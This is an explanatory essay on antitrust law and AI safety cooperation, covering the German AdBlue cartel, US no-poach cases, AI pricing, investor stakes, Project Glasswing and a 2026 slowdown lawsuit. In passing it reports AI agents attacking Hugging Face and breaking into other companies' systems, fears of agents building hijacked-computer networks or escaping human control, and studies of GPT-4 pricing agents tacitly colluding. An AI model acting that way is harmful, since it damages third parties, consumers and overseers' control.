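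The consequences of overestimating a rival also differ. When the United States overestimated Soviet missiles, it spent money on weapons it didn't need and gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more. If American developers overestimate China and skimp on safety as a result, their haste could cause a disaster.

Verification might be easier for AI than for biological weapons, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and large data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could measure computing power at the factory or the data centre, roughly as analysts counted missile launchers from satellite images.

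But a missile launcher has one purpose, while the same chips can serve customers one day and train a more dangerous model the next. A company can also rent chips in another country, and better training methods let it do more with the chips it has. Counting chips would limit how far a secret project could go, but it would not show whether one existed. To detect one, inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for. Biological weapons inspectors have a similar problem with fermentation tanks, which can produce either a vaccine or a weapon.

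## Car makers that agreed not to compete on cleaner engines

The arms races of the Cold War grew out of mistrust between rivals, but rivals who trust each other can also harm the public by agreeing to do less for safety or the environment. Antitrust authorities accused car makers of this in the United States in 1969 and in the European Union in 2019. Both cases concerned equipment for cleaning exhaust rather than car prices.

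### What the German engineers agreed

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are poisonous. In 2007 the European Union announced that from 2014 new diesel models could emit no more than 0.08 grams of NOx per kilometre, less than half the previous limit. For larger cars, manufacturers responded mainly by fitting systems that spray a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, where it turns NOx into nitrogen and water.

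AdBlue needs its own tank, and a bigger tank took up luggage space. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each extra litre of tank also cost about €42. Manufacturers wanted a full tank to last until the car's yearly service so that drivers wouldn't have to refill it themselves. With one refill a year, a smaller tank meant less AdBlue per kilometre and more pollution.

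Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had met regularly since the 1990s. The European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Objections to BMW Daimler and VW* (2019) refers to these meetings as the "circle of five". Chassis managers wanted small AdBlue tanks, which were light and cheap and left room for golf bags. After a first attempt to limit tank sizes failed, an internal report described an "urgent need for cooperation". In May 2014 Audi warned the others by email that the new emissions limit could require more AdBlue and therefore larger, costlier tanks.

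The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, announced its decision in July 2021. According to the Commission's letter summarising it, *Case AT.40178* (2021), the three companies coordinated AdBlue tank sizes and the distance between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. They also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. Each company therefore had less reason to fear that a rival would offer a cleaner car. The Commission objected that this conduct could restrict competition on cleaning exhaust "beyond regulatory requirements".

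### Exposure and fines

The German magazine *Der Spiegel* exposed the working groups in 2017, according to CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*. The Commission's inspectors searched the companies' premises that October. Daimler revealed the cartel to the Commission and so avoided a fine of €727 million. Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million, according to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding on car emission* (2021).

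The fines would have come to about €2.7 billion without reductions. The Commission took off 20% because it had never punished this kind of cartel before and 10% because the companies settled, and it gave Volkswagen a further 45% off for cooperating. Alé-Chilet and colleagues think Daimler and Volkswagen came forward because an American investigation of Volkswagen was likely to uncover their documents anyway. The cartel might have stayed hidden without that investigation, which was about a separate scandal over defeat devices, software that recognises a laboratory test and cleans the exhaust properly only then.

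### Why the agreement was illegal even if nobody followed it

EU law treats some agreements as restrictions of competition "by object", which are harmful enough by nature that the Commission doesn't have to prove any effect. The treaty expressly mentions limits on technical development. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes that the Commission had never based a case on such limits before, and that the companies could not defend themselves by saying they had not carried out the agreement.

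BMW's spokesman, Rebstock, said in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that the talks had no influence on the company's products, and that BMW fitted tanks much larger than the agreed sizes. He also pointed out that the Commission had dropped two more serious charges: that the companies had jointly developed software to restrict AdBlue dosing, and that they had delayed particle filters for petrol cars. The Commission also found no sign that the companies had coordinated on defeat devices.

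The rule makes sense for technology, because it is hard to prove what engineers would have built if they had never met. But it also means the decision does not show that the agreement made any car dirtier.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues found that diesel cars with AdBlue systems emitted about three times the legal limit on average in road tests, and that nearly three-quarters of the models exceeded it. The average AdBlue tank held 16 litres, but compliance would have required about 30. The three companies' cars carried about 8% less AdBlue, relative to the fuel they burned, than other manufacturers' cars. So the companies seem to have agreed to do less than the law required, although the Commission described an agreement not to do more than it required.

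Other manufacturers also fell short, so the agreement can't explain all of the excess pollution. In one of the economists' estimates, the whole industry would have complied without the agreement, while in another it would still have exceeded the limit, but by less. Across their scenarios, the agreement cost society between €1.6 billion and €5.6 billion.

The agreement gave car buyers cheaper cars with more luggage space, while other people breathed the fumes. Buyers therefore had little reason to punish the companies by buying elsewhere. An antitrust authority that looked only for harm to customers would have missed the collusion.

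### Why each firm fears a cleaner rival

A cleaner rival should be good for a car maker's sales, because the rival's cars cost more to build and have less luggage space. Alé-Chilet and colleagues show that firms will agree to clean less only if a rival's cleaner cars raise the penalties each of them expects for breaking the rules. They give three reasons why this could happen:

- a regulator that doesn't know how much AdBlue a car needs can compare manufacturers, and a small tank looks suspicious beside a large one;
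- a rival that obeys the rules loses business to one that breaks them, so it has reason to report the offender;
- when every firm breaks the rules, they share the blame, and a government may hesitate to punish a whole industry (car making employs 11% of Germany's manufacturing workers).

Suppose two companies each choose between large tanks that meet the limit and small ones that don't. The table shows one company's profit in millions of euros. The numbers are invented.

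| | Rival fits large tanks | Rival fits small tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Company fits large tanks | 100 | 85 |
| Company fits small tanks | 120 − 30 in expected penalties = 90 | 110 − 5 in expected penalties = 105 |

If the rival fits large tanks, the company should too, because small ones would increase its sales but expose it to a heavy penalty. If both fit small tanks, neither looks unusual, and each makes 105 instead of 100. Neither would fit small tanks alone, so they have a reason to meet.

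In this example the agreement holds without threats. A member of a price cartel can gain by secretly undercutting the others, but here a company that went back to large tanks would drop from 105 to 85. Real agreements may be less stable. Alé-Chilet and colleagues read Audi's email as a sign that companies were tempted to fit larger tanks, and suggest that the others could have punished a company that did so by excluding it from joint research.

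### The American smog case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. According to Pop History Dig, the department alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to delay devices that reduce pollution from cars. The companies had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on such devices, and the government alleged that they had also agreed to install the devices only on a common date.

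Sharing patents spreads a good invention quickly, but it also leaves the inventor with no lead over its rivals. In Gan's model, the lack of a lead removed the pressure to race, but it gave the car makers less reason to invent something that protected the public. A common installation date would have weakened that incentive further, because no company could fit a device early and show regulators that the others could do it too.

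Outside firms could still undermine such an agreement. Time's *Autos* reports that the government claimed the manufacturers finally fitted pollution-control devices only because companies outside the industry had developed similar ones. The government also accused the manufacturers of using their patent agreement to hold down what they paid for outsiders' patents. The manufacturers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

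After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled without a trial or any admission of guilt. The settlement was a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. According to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators.

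The US District Court for the Central District of California later loosened the terms. Its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed the manufacturers to do joint research and submit joint statements to regulators. They still could not agree to restrict each other's installation dates, to refrain from submitting their own statements or to delay devices, as they had allegedly done before. They also had to license their older shared patents free of charge to anyone who asked.

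The smog case is weaker evidence than the European one because the settlement did not establish whether the manufacturers had delayed anything. Plaintiffs in later private lawsuits conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to a ruling reproduced in Hall Approved's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

### Cooperation that the Commission accepted

The German engineers had good reasons to work together at first. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) reports that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's head of competition policy, said their cooperation had helped bring AdBlue systems "swiftly to the market" but later "went wrong". This happened when the companies moved from making the technology work to agreeing how much of it each would offer.

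In its letter, the Commission's competition department listed eight kinds of cooperation between the companies that it saw no reason to investigate further. Six of them are useful for judging agreements between AI developers.

| Cooperation | The department's reason for accepting it |
|---|---|
| A shared software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company set the doses for its own models |
| Joint development of liquid AdBlue systems only | Each remained free to develop and sell other technologies |
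| Minimum quality requirements for parts | Each remained free to demand more |
| A standard filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, and cleaning did not seem to suffer |
| Planning a supply network for AdBlue | The companies shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
| A common position on future laws | They could use it to influence legislation, but not to coordinate their conduct in the market |

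The letter is the department's opinion and not a formal decision, so it gives companies guidance rather than immunity.

### Agreeing on less safety, or on more

AI developers know far more than regulators about how much testing and monitoring a model needs, just as the car makers knew more about AdBlue. An official who can't judge one company's precautions directly can compare them with another's. For example, officials know from OpenAI that a leading company can operate with a computing overhead of about 20% for monitoring. If the leading developers had privately agreed on a limit of 5% and called it an industry standard, no company would have looked careless, and officials might never have learned that 20% was possible.

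Firms might instead agree to do more for safety because each fears losing business if it tests alone, as Alder and Birch would have. In Alé-Chilet and colleagues' model, a joint scheme can raise firms' efforts as well as lower them. Firms may all gain by agreeing to take more care if one firm's extra care mainly helps its rivals take its customers, but they may gain by agreeing to take less if that care mainly makes its rivals look negligent.

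The first agreement helps the public and the second harms it, but companies could describe both as cooperation on safety. Even the first can leave customers worse off, and American courts have been reluctant to accept safety as an excuse for restraining competition.

### Facts that would tell them apart

An agreement that sets a minimum leaves every company free to exceed it. The written terms give some evidence of whether an agreement does this, but the companies' conduct is better evidence. If several developers with different budgets and models all do exactly the minimum, regulators should ask why none of them does more.

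Regulators can also compare the members of an agreement with companies outside it, and with what the members did before. An agreement to do more should lead to longer tests or better monitoring than the members had before it. The German companies did less than manufacturers outside their group. Comparing members with outsiders understates the problem if the outsiders copied the members, as some car makers may have done.

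When the European Union introduced a more realistic emissions test, the German companies increased their AdBlue doses and their cars became much cleaner on the road, which suggests they could have done this earlier. Similarly, if AI developers quickly fixed a weakness once an outside evaluator began testing for it, regulators would have reason to ask whether the developers had agreed not to fix it earlier. But the developers might also have discovered the fix only recently.

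Developers can warn each other about a security flaw or compare test methods without revealing how much each plans to spend on safety. If they exchange those plans, each learns how little it can do without standing out. For the same reason, each company should remain free to tell a regulator that a stricter rule is practical, even when its trade association says otherwise.

A common start date for a safeguard may or may not be a sign of collusion. Companies may need one if the safeguard is expensive and the first to adopt it would lose customers. But if several developers have a cheap safeguard ready and all wait for the same day, they look more like the car makers in the smog case.

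Companies' openness about the purpose of their talks is only slightly reassuring. BMW says the companies told the oil industry and two trade associations what their AdBlue talks were for, but regulators would learn more from the agreement itself. The 1982 judgment required the American car makers to give the Justice Department copies of certain agreements, including any that restricted publicity about their research on emission controls. AI developers could likewise give regulators copies of their safety agreements.

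## Prices, shared investors and information sharing among AI developers

The German car makers kept competing for customers while limiting competition on cleaner exhaust. AI developers could likewise compete hard for customers and collude on something customers don't see. Apart from an alleged agreement to slow development, which has led to a lawsuit, the main places to look for collusion are prices, ownership and the information that rivals exchange. There is also a precedent among technology companies, including Google, which is now a frontier developer.

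### Agreements not to recruit

Recruiters often phone skilled people who already have a job, a practice called cold calling. An employee who gets such a call learns what another company would pay and can use that to ask for a raise, even if she stays. In September 2010 the US Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of making agreements not to cold-call.

The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements* describes agreements that Apple had with Adobe by May 2005, Google by 2006 and Pixar by April 2007. Google promised in June 2007 not to call Intuit's employees and had an agreement with Intel by that September. Senior executives made and managed the agreements. Apple kept a "Do Not Call List", Adobe listed "Companies that are off limits", and Pixar's executives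 told their personnel staff to keep a paper trail.

The agreements covered all jobs in all locations and had no end date. The department said they were broader than any joint project could reasonably need, which suggests that a narrower promise might have been legal. For example, two companies whose engineers design a chip together might promise not to hire from each other's team until the chip is finished.

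The six companies settled immediately. The settlement barred them for five years from making any agreement that prevented anyone from competing for employees, through cold calls or otherwise. The employees then sued for compensation in 2011. In 2014, Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement that she considered inadequate, according to Fox Business' *Judge approves $415 million settlement in suit alleging Apple, Google colluded*.

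In September 2015 the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a settlement of $415 million from Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel, on top of $20 million from Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar. According to its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2015), the total came to about 14% of the $3.07 billion that the 64,466 employees in the case claimed to have lost. Each would get about $5,800 (Liedtke, *Judge approves $415M settlement in Apple, Google wage case*, 2015). If they had won at trial, they could have received more than $100,000 each, because American antitrust law triples damages. The companies disputed the $3.07 billion estimate, and no jury ever decided how much the agreements had reduced pay.

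The evidence of these agreements was inside the companies, and nobody could have found it by watching the prices of phones or software. The employees' lawyers reviewed more than 3.2 million pages of documents and took part in nearly 100 depositions to build their case. Outsiders who study only public prices in the AI market could miss a similar agreement.

### Falling prices

Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, a fall of roughly 19-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed test score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

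These estimates differ mainly because they cover different abilities and periods. A new ability is expensive while only the largest models have it, and its price drops quickly once small models have it too. Training for a particular test can also exaggerate the drop. A lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper, because many newer models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply.

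The price of the best available model has fallen much less. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and the same for the much better Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It charged $5 for Opus 4.5 that November.

The lead has also changed hands often. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place until March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Within a year OpenAI had regained the lead, and Google and xAI had each held it.

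A price cartel among AI developers would probably not have lasted, because each new leader had a better product and good reason to want a larger share of the market. Open-weight models also limit what a cartel can charge.

A cartel can also cut its prices when its costs fall, so falling prices alone do not prove that firms are competing. If demand follows a straight line, a cartel that prices like a monopolist passes on only half of any saving, so a $10 fall in its costs lowers its price by $5. But if a 1% price cut always raises sales by the same percentage, the cartel's price falls by the same percentage as its costs. To tell a cartel from competing firms, an investigator would need to know what each model costs to run, which developers rarely disclose.

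Even a good test for a price cartel would miss agreements about anything other than price. Developers could agree to cap researchers' pay or to refuse certain customers while token prices kept falling. An agreement to do less safety testing would lower their costs and might lower their prices too.

### Language models that set prices

Prices could also rise without any agreement between companies if the companies let language models set them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, which both told the agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest collusion. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both sets, and profits came close to a monopoly's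 under one. The agents also charged more after the researchers replaced their plans with text about avoiding price wars. A later check with GPT-5.2 gave similar results. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a different model and found that two agents told to value long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 7% when one agent had less data about its rival's prices. Three agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, but five charged only 3% more. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents moved towards competitive prices if they periodically revised a range of possible prices using summaries of their own profits. All three studies simulate simple markets, so they show that AI pricing can weaken competition but not how often it does. They are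 also more relevant to the prices that airlines and shops set with AI than to what developers charge for their models.

### Owning part of a rival

A company that owns part of a competitor receives part of that competitor's profit, so it gains less by taking the competitor's customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are in this position because they invest in AI developers and also build their own models. The Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists the investments that public sources had reported by January 2025.

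| Investor | Developer | Reported investment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13.75 billion |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | $2.55 billion |

The ties have since multiplied. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's study and owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, writes that Amazon has agreed to invest billions in OpenAI as well. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers compete for, has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

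Owning a stake in a competitor can discourage a company from cutting prices, even without any agreement between the two. Suppose Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI, is considering a price cut on its own AI products. The cut would cost it $85 million on sales to existing customers and bring in $100 million of profit from new ones, a net gain of $15 million. But if OpenAI lost $80 million of profit as a result, Microsoft's share of that loss would be $21.6 million, and it would be $6.6 million better off leaving its prices alone. All the figures except the 27% are invented.

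The stake does not give OpenAI the same reason to hold back, because OpenAI doesn't share in Microsoft's profits. OpenAI might still compete less if Microsoft could influence its decisions. FTC staff found that some of the partnerships gave investors consultation rights, exclusive or preferential treatment, or possible influence through board seats. An investor such as Nvidia, which has stakes in two rival developers, might also prefer that they not undercut each other, but it would need some influence over them to act on this.

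The partnerships also gave investors access to information that ordinary competitors don't have, which could include a developer's methods, finances, customer usage and revenue. An investor could use it to build a better rival product, which would increase competition, or to follow the developer's plans closely enough that neither company has to compete hard.

Jing raises a related concern about SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI and agreed in April 2026 to supply Anthropic with computing power in a $45 billion deal. SpaceX could learn about Anthropic's training schedule or pressure the company by providing worse service. It might also compete less aggressively against a customer that pays it so much.

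But the same deals help developers compete. Anthropic might never have challenged OpenAI and Google without outside money and discounted computing power. The investors also don't always get their way. Jing reports that OpenAI threatened antitrust action over requirements to spend money on Microsoft's cloud, which it considered too restrictive, and later signed a cloud deal with Amazon.

The clearest risk to competition in the FTC's findings may be to smaller cloud companies. The partnerships required developers to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. A smaller cloud company might offer a better price and still lose the business because it can't invest billions in the developer. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in a statement that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key resources.

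The FTC's staff did not assess whether any company had broken the law. They listed possible effects on competition only as "areas to watch", and the commissioners disagreed about even that. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, voted to publish the report but told readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He objected that the study covered only three partnerships and took less than a year. But he also wanted the FTC to prevent large technology companies from controlling AI developers in order to weaken potential competitors. Ferguson has since become the FTC's chairman.

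Jing acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Nvidia has given priority for chips to the developers it invests in. The evidence on ownership is therefore about incentives rather than conduct. If Microsoft's stake in OpenAI weakens competition, Microsoft is likely to offer smaller discounts to customers who would otherwise choose OpenAI than to similar customers who would otherwise choose Google. The FTC could check this in Microsoft's sales records.

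### Sharing information about model copying

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". US developers object when Chinese companies distil US models in breach of the developers' terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect this. They founded the Forum, a non-profit, with Microsoft in 2023.

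AI developers have a good security reason to share information about attempts to copy their models. Someone who wants to copy several models can spread their questions over many accounts at different companies, so no single company sees the whole pattern. A copy may also have much of the original's ability without its safeguards. US companies worry that Chinese imitations could threaten national security, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

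The copies are also cheap competitors, which creates a difficulty under antitrust law. By making copying harder, the leading developers may protect their prices as well as their security. Their discussions could also reveal who their customers are and how much each one uses. And if they agreed to cut off the same accounts, a customer wrongly accused by one company would lose access to all of them. Chinese state media saw the sharing as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress".

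In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the arrangement. He said his division monitored collaboration in AI and was open to "creative solutions", but still had to stop unlawful collaboration.

The danger to competition depends on what the companies exchange. A description of the questions that copiers tend to ask would help each company find suspicious accounts among its own customers. It could then decide for itself whether to close them. The companies don't need each other's prices, sales or release plans to do this, and regulators should be suspicious of companies that exchange them. The European Commission's competition department made a similar distinction about the car makers' figures on AdBlue demand.

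### Project Glasswing

In 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly. The members include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike. They may use the model only to find and fix security flaws, and they share what they learn with each other.

The case for keeping the model private is that attackers could use it too. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws in a single day, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the model could carry out a cyberattack by itself. Experts had missed some of these flaws for decades. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have used the flaws before software companies could fix them. Fixing a widely used operating system also protects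 people who have no connection with the project.

Madhavi Singh argues on ProMarket that the project may break American antitrust law, for two main reasons. Forty powerful companies that exchange technical information might start to behave alike in the market. And companies outside the group, such as smaller security firms, can't use the model to improve their products or protect their systems, so Google, for example, can secure its browser before a smaller rival can. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle are also outside the group, and Singh finds it unclear how the members qualified.

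Singh is also wary of the security claims. OpenAI once held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared large-scale harm, but that harm did not follow the eventual release. That is a reason to check such claims, though the claims about Mythos are easier to check than those about GPT-2's text, because software companies can test directly whether Mythos has found real flaws in their programs.

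Her objection about exclusion depends heavily on who chose the members. American law generally lets a company decide whom to deal with, so Anthropic would be in a fairly strong position if it had drawn up the list alone. A list from which Google had helped to exclude a rival browser maker would be much harder to defend. The length of the head start also matters, because a few months may be enough to repair the worst flaws, while several years of exclusive access would give members a lasting advantage over competitors.

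### Cooperating without official guidance

Companies that want to cooperate on security have little official guidance on what the law allows. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agencies argued that the guidelines failed to address technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing, and risked creating safe harbours (categories of conduct that regulators presume to be lawful) with no basis in the antitrust statutes.

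The International Center for Law & Economics replies that the old safe harbours gave nobody immunity and covered only arrangements very unlikely to do harm. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies had not issued any guidelines when aicentral later published its article. The centre has proposed a market-share threshold of 25% for joint research. If that applied to the members' combined share, it would probably exclude most joint work among the leading developers.

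In the meantime, Singh suggests that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed collaboration. The process could set limits on what the members exchange, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they may use the model for. The department could still sue later, but a favourable letter would make that much less likely. The department can also act quickly, as it did for companies that cooperated to supply protective equipment and medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic.

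## The 2026 proposal to slow AI development together, and the lawsuit against it

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (the new name of Elon Musk's xAI) publicly supported slowing down AI development. Six days later, four of their customers sued the companies, arguing that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are breaking antitrust law. The real companies' plan resembles Alder and Birch's pact, but it is much vaguer and may not amount to an agreement.

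### How the proposal came about

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer AI to advance more slowly. In June the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Pausing alone, it thought, would only change who was in front, as Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

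In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition by employees of leading AI companies, asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. A request to the government has much stronger legal protection than a private agreement between companies.

Amodei (2026) published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could speed up progress further, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved the same way could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical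 levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
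3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China's.

The second step raises the antitrust problems, and Amodei admitted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He asked the US government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. But he wrote that laws take time and that companies should meanwhile work together voluntarily to set standards.

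Musk shared the essay about an hour later with the comment "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Hassabis also expressed support. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker commitment than Amodei's, because a company can still use its best unreleased model to build the next one.

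Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The customers filed their case, Buist v. Anthropic, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 18 September. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports for the Associated Press that the four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. They want triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction (a court order to stop).

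The plaintiffs' evidence is almost all public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' posts that day as acceptance, and trace the plan back to the July petition. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

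The plaintiffs also argue that by asking for a waiver, the companies showed they knew their plan was coordination between competitors, and that by going ahead without one, they showed intent. The first half of this argument is weak, because a careful company might ask for a waiver even if it thought its plan was probably legal. If courts treated such requests as admissions, companies would stop making them.

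The plaintiffs claim an injury because subscribers get less for their money when models improve more slowly. To use invented numbers, if a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 30 million people, the loss would be $30 million a month, and triple damages would be $90 million. But the plaintiffs would have to show that the models would have been better without the alleged agreement, which will be difficult because developers kept releasing new ones. They have an easier task with the injunction, since American antitrust law allows one against a threatened loss.

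The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding together to slow down. They argue that antitrust law does not let rivals decide among themselves that competing has become "too dangerous", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. They don't claim that the companies are only pretending to worry about safety, and they don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

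SpaceXAI tried to leave the case by invoking arbitration, in which a private arbitrator settles a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the rest of the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not settle whether the companies had made an agreement or whether it was illegal, and the case was still pending later that week.

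On 12 November, non-profit organisations sued the same four companies and Meta in a Californian state court for the opposite reason. They want a freeze on advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The two lawsuits do not strictly contradict each other, because a court order to stop would not be an agreement between competitors.

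### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A company that acts alone cannot violate it. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does, and to start assisting that project. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help, which would create an agreement between them.

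An agreement does not have to be written or secret. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a Texas cinema manager sent eight film distributors a letter that named them all as recipients and asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for their films. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had spoken to each other, because each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan would work only if they all took part.

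This precedent helps the subscribers, because Amodei also proposed a plan to all his rivals at once. But the distributors in that case knew exactly what they were being asked to do, and they did it. Amodei's essay proposed limits on progress without giving a number or a start date, which makes them hard to agree to. A court could read "Dario is right" either as a commitment or as an opinion about what the industry and the government should do.

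Parallel conduct is not enough to prove an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding. Plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not just possible. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, but each had reason enough to do so on its own because it had discovered that its models were breaking into other companies' systems.

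Lehane's statement is therefore more useful to the plaintiffs than the pauses, because it confirms private contact between three of the four companies, but it does not establish what they were working on. If they were comparing ways to contain runaway agents, they were not necessarily limiting how fast anyone developed AI. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, since Lehane did not name it and Musk doubted that research would slow.

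Section 1 does not prohibit tacit collusion. Two developers who each held back because they expected the other to race otherwise, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would be acting lawfully so long as neither promised the other anything. Under a different statute, though, the FTC can act against a mere invitation to collude. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using an investor call to offer its only major rival a truce in their price war, and Valassis settled. Private plaintiffs can't sue under that statute, so the subscribers need to prove there was an agreement.

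### How courts judge an agreement

Developers who want to cooperate on safety could agree to share the results of safety tests, adopt common criteria that a model must meet before release, or cap the speed of training. All three would be agreements under section 1, but courts would not judge them the same way.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal regardless of any justification. These include price-fixing and, usually, output restrictions. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendant can then show that it also benefits competition. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

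The choice between the *per se* rule and the rule of reason often decides the case, and courts don't make it automatically. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), a college sports association had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Supreme Court said that such limits on output are ordinarily illegal *per se*, but it applied the rule of reason because sports leagues can't exist without some cooperation, and the association still lost.

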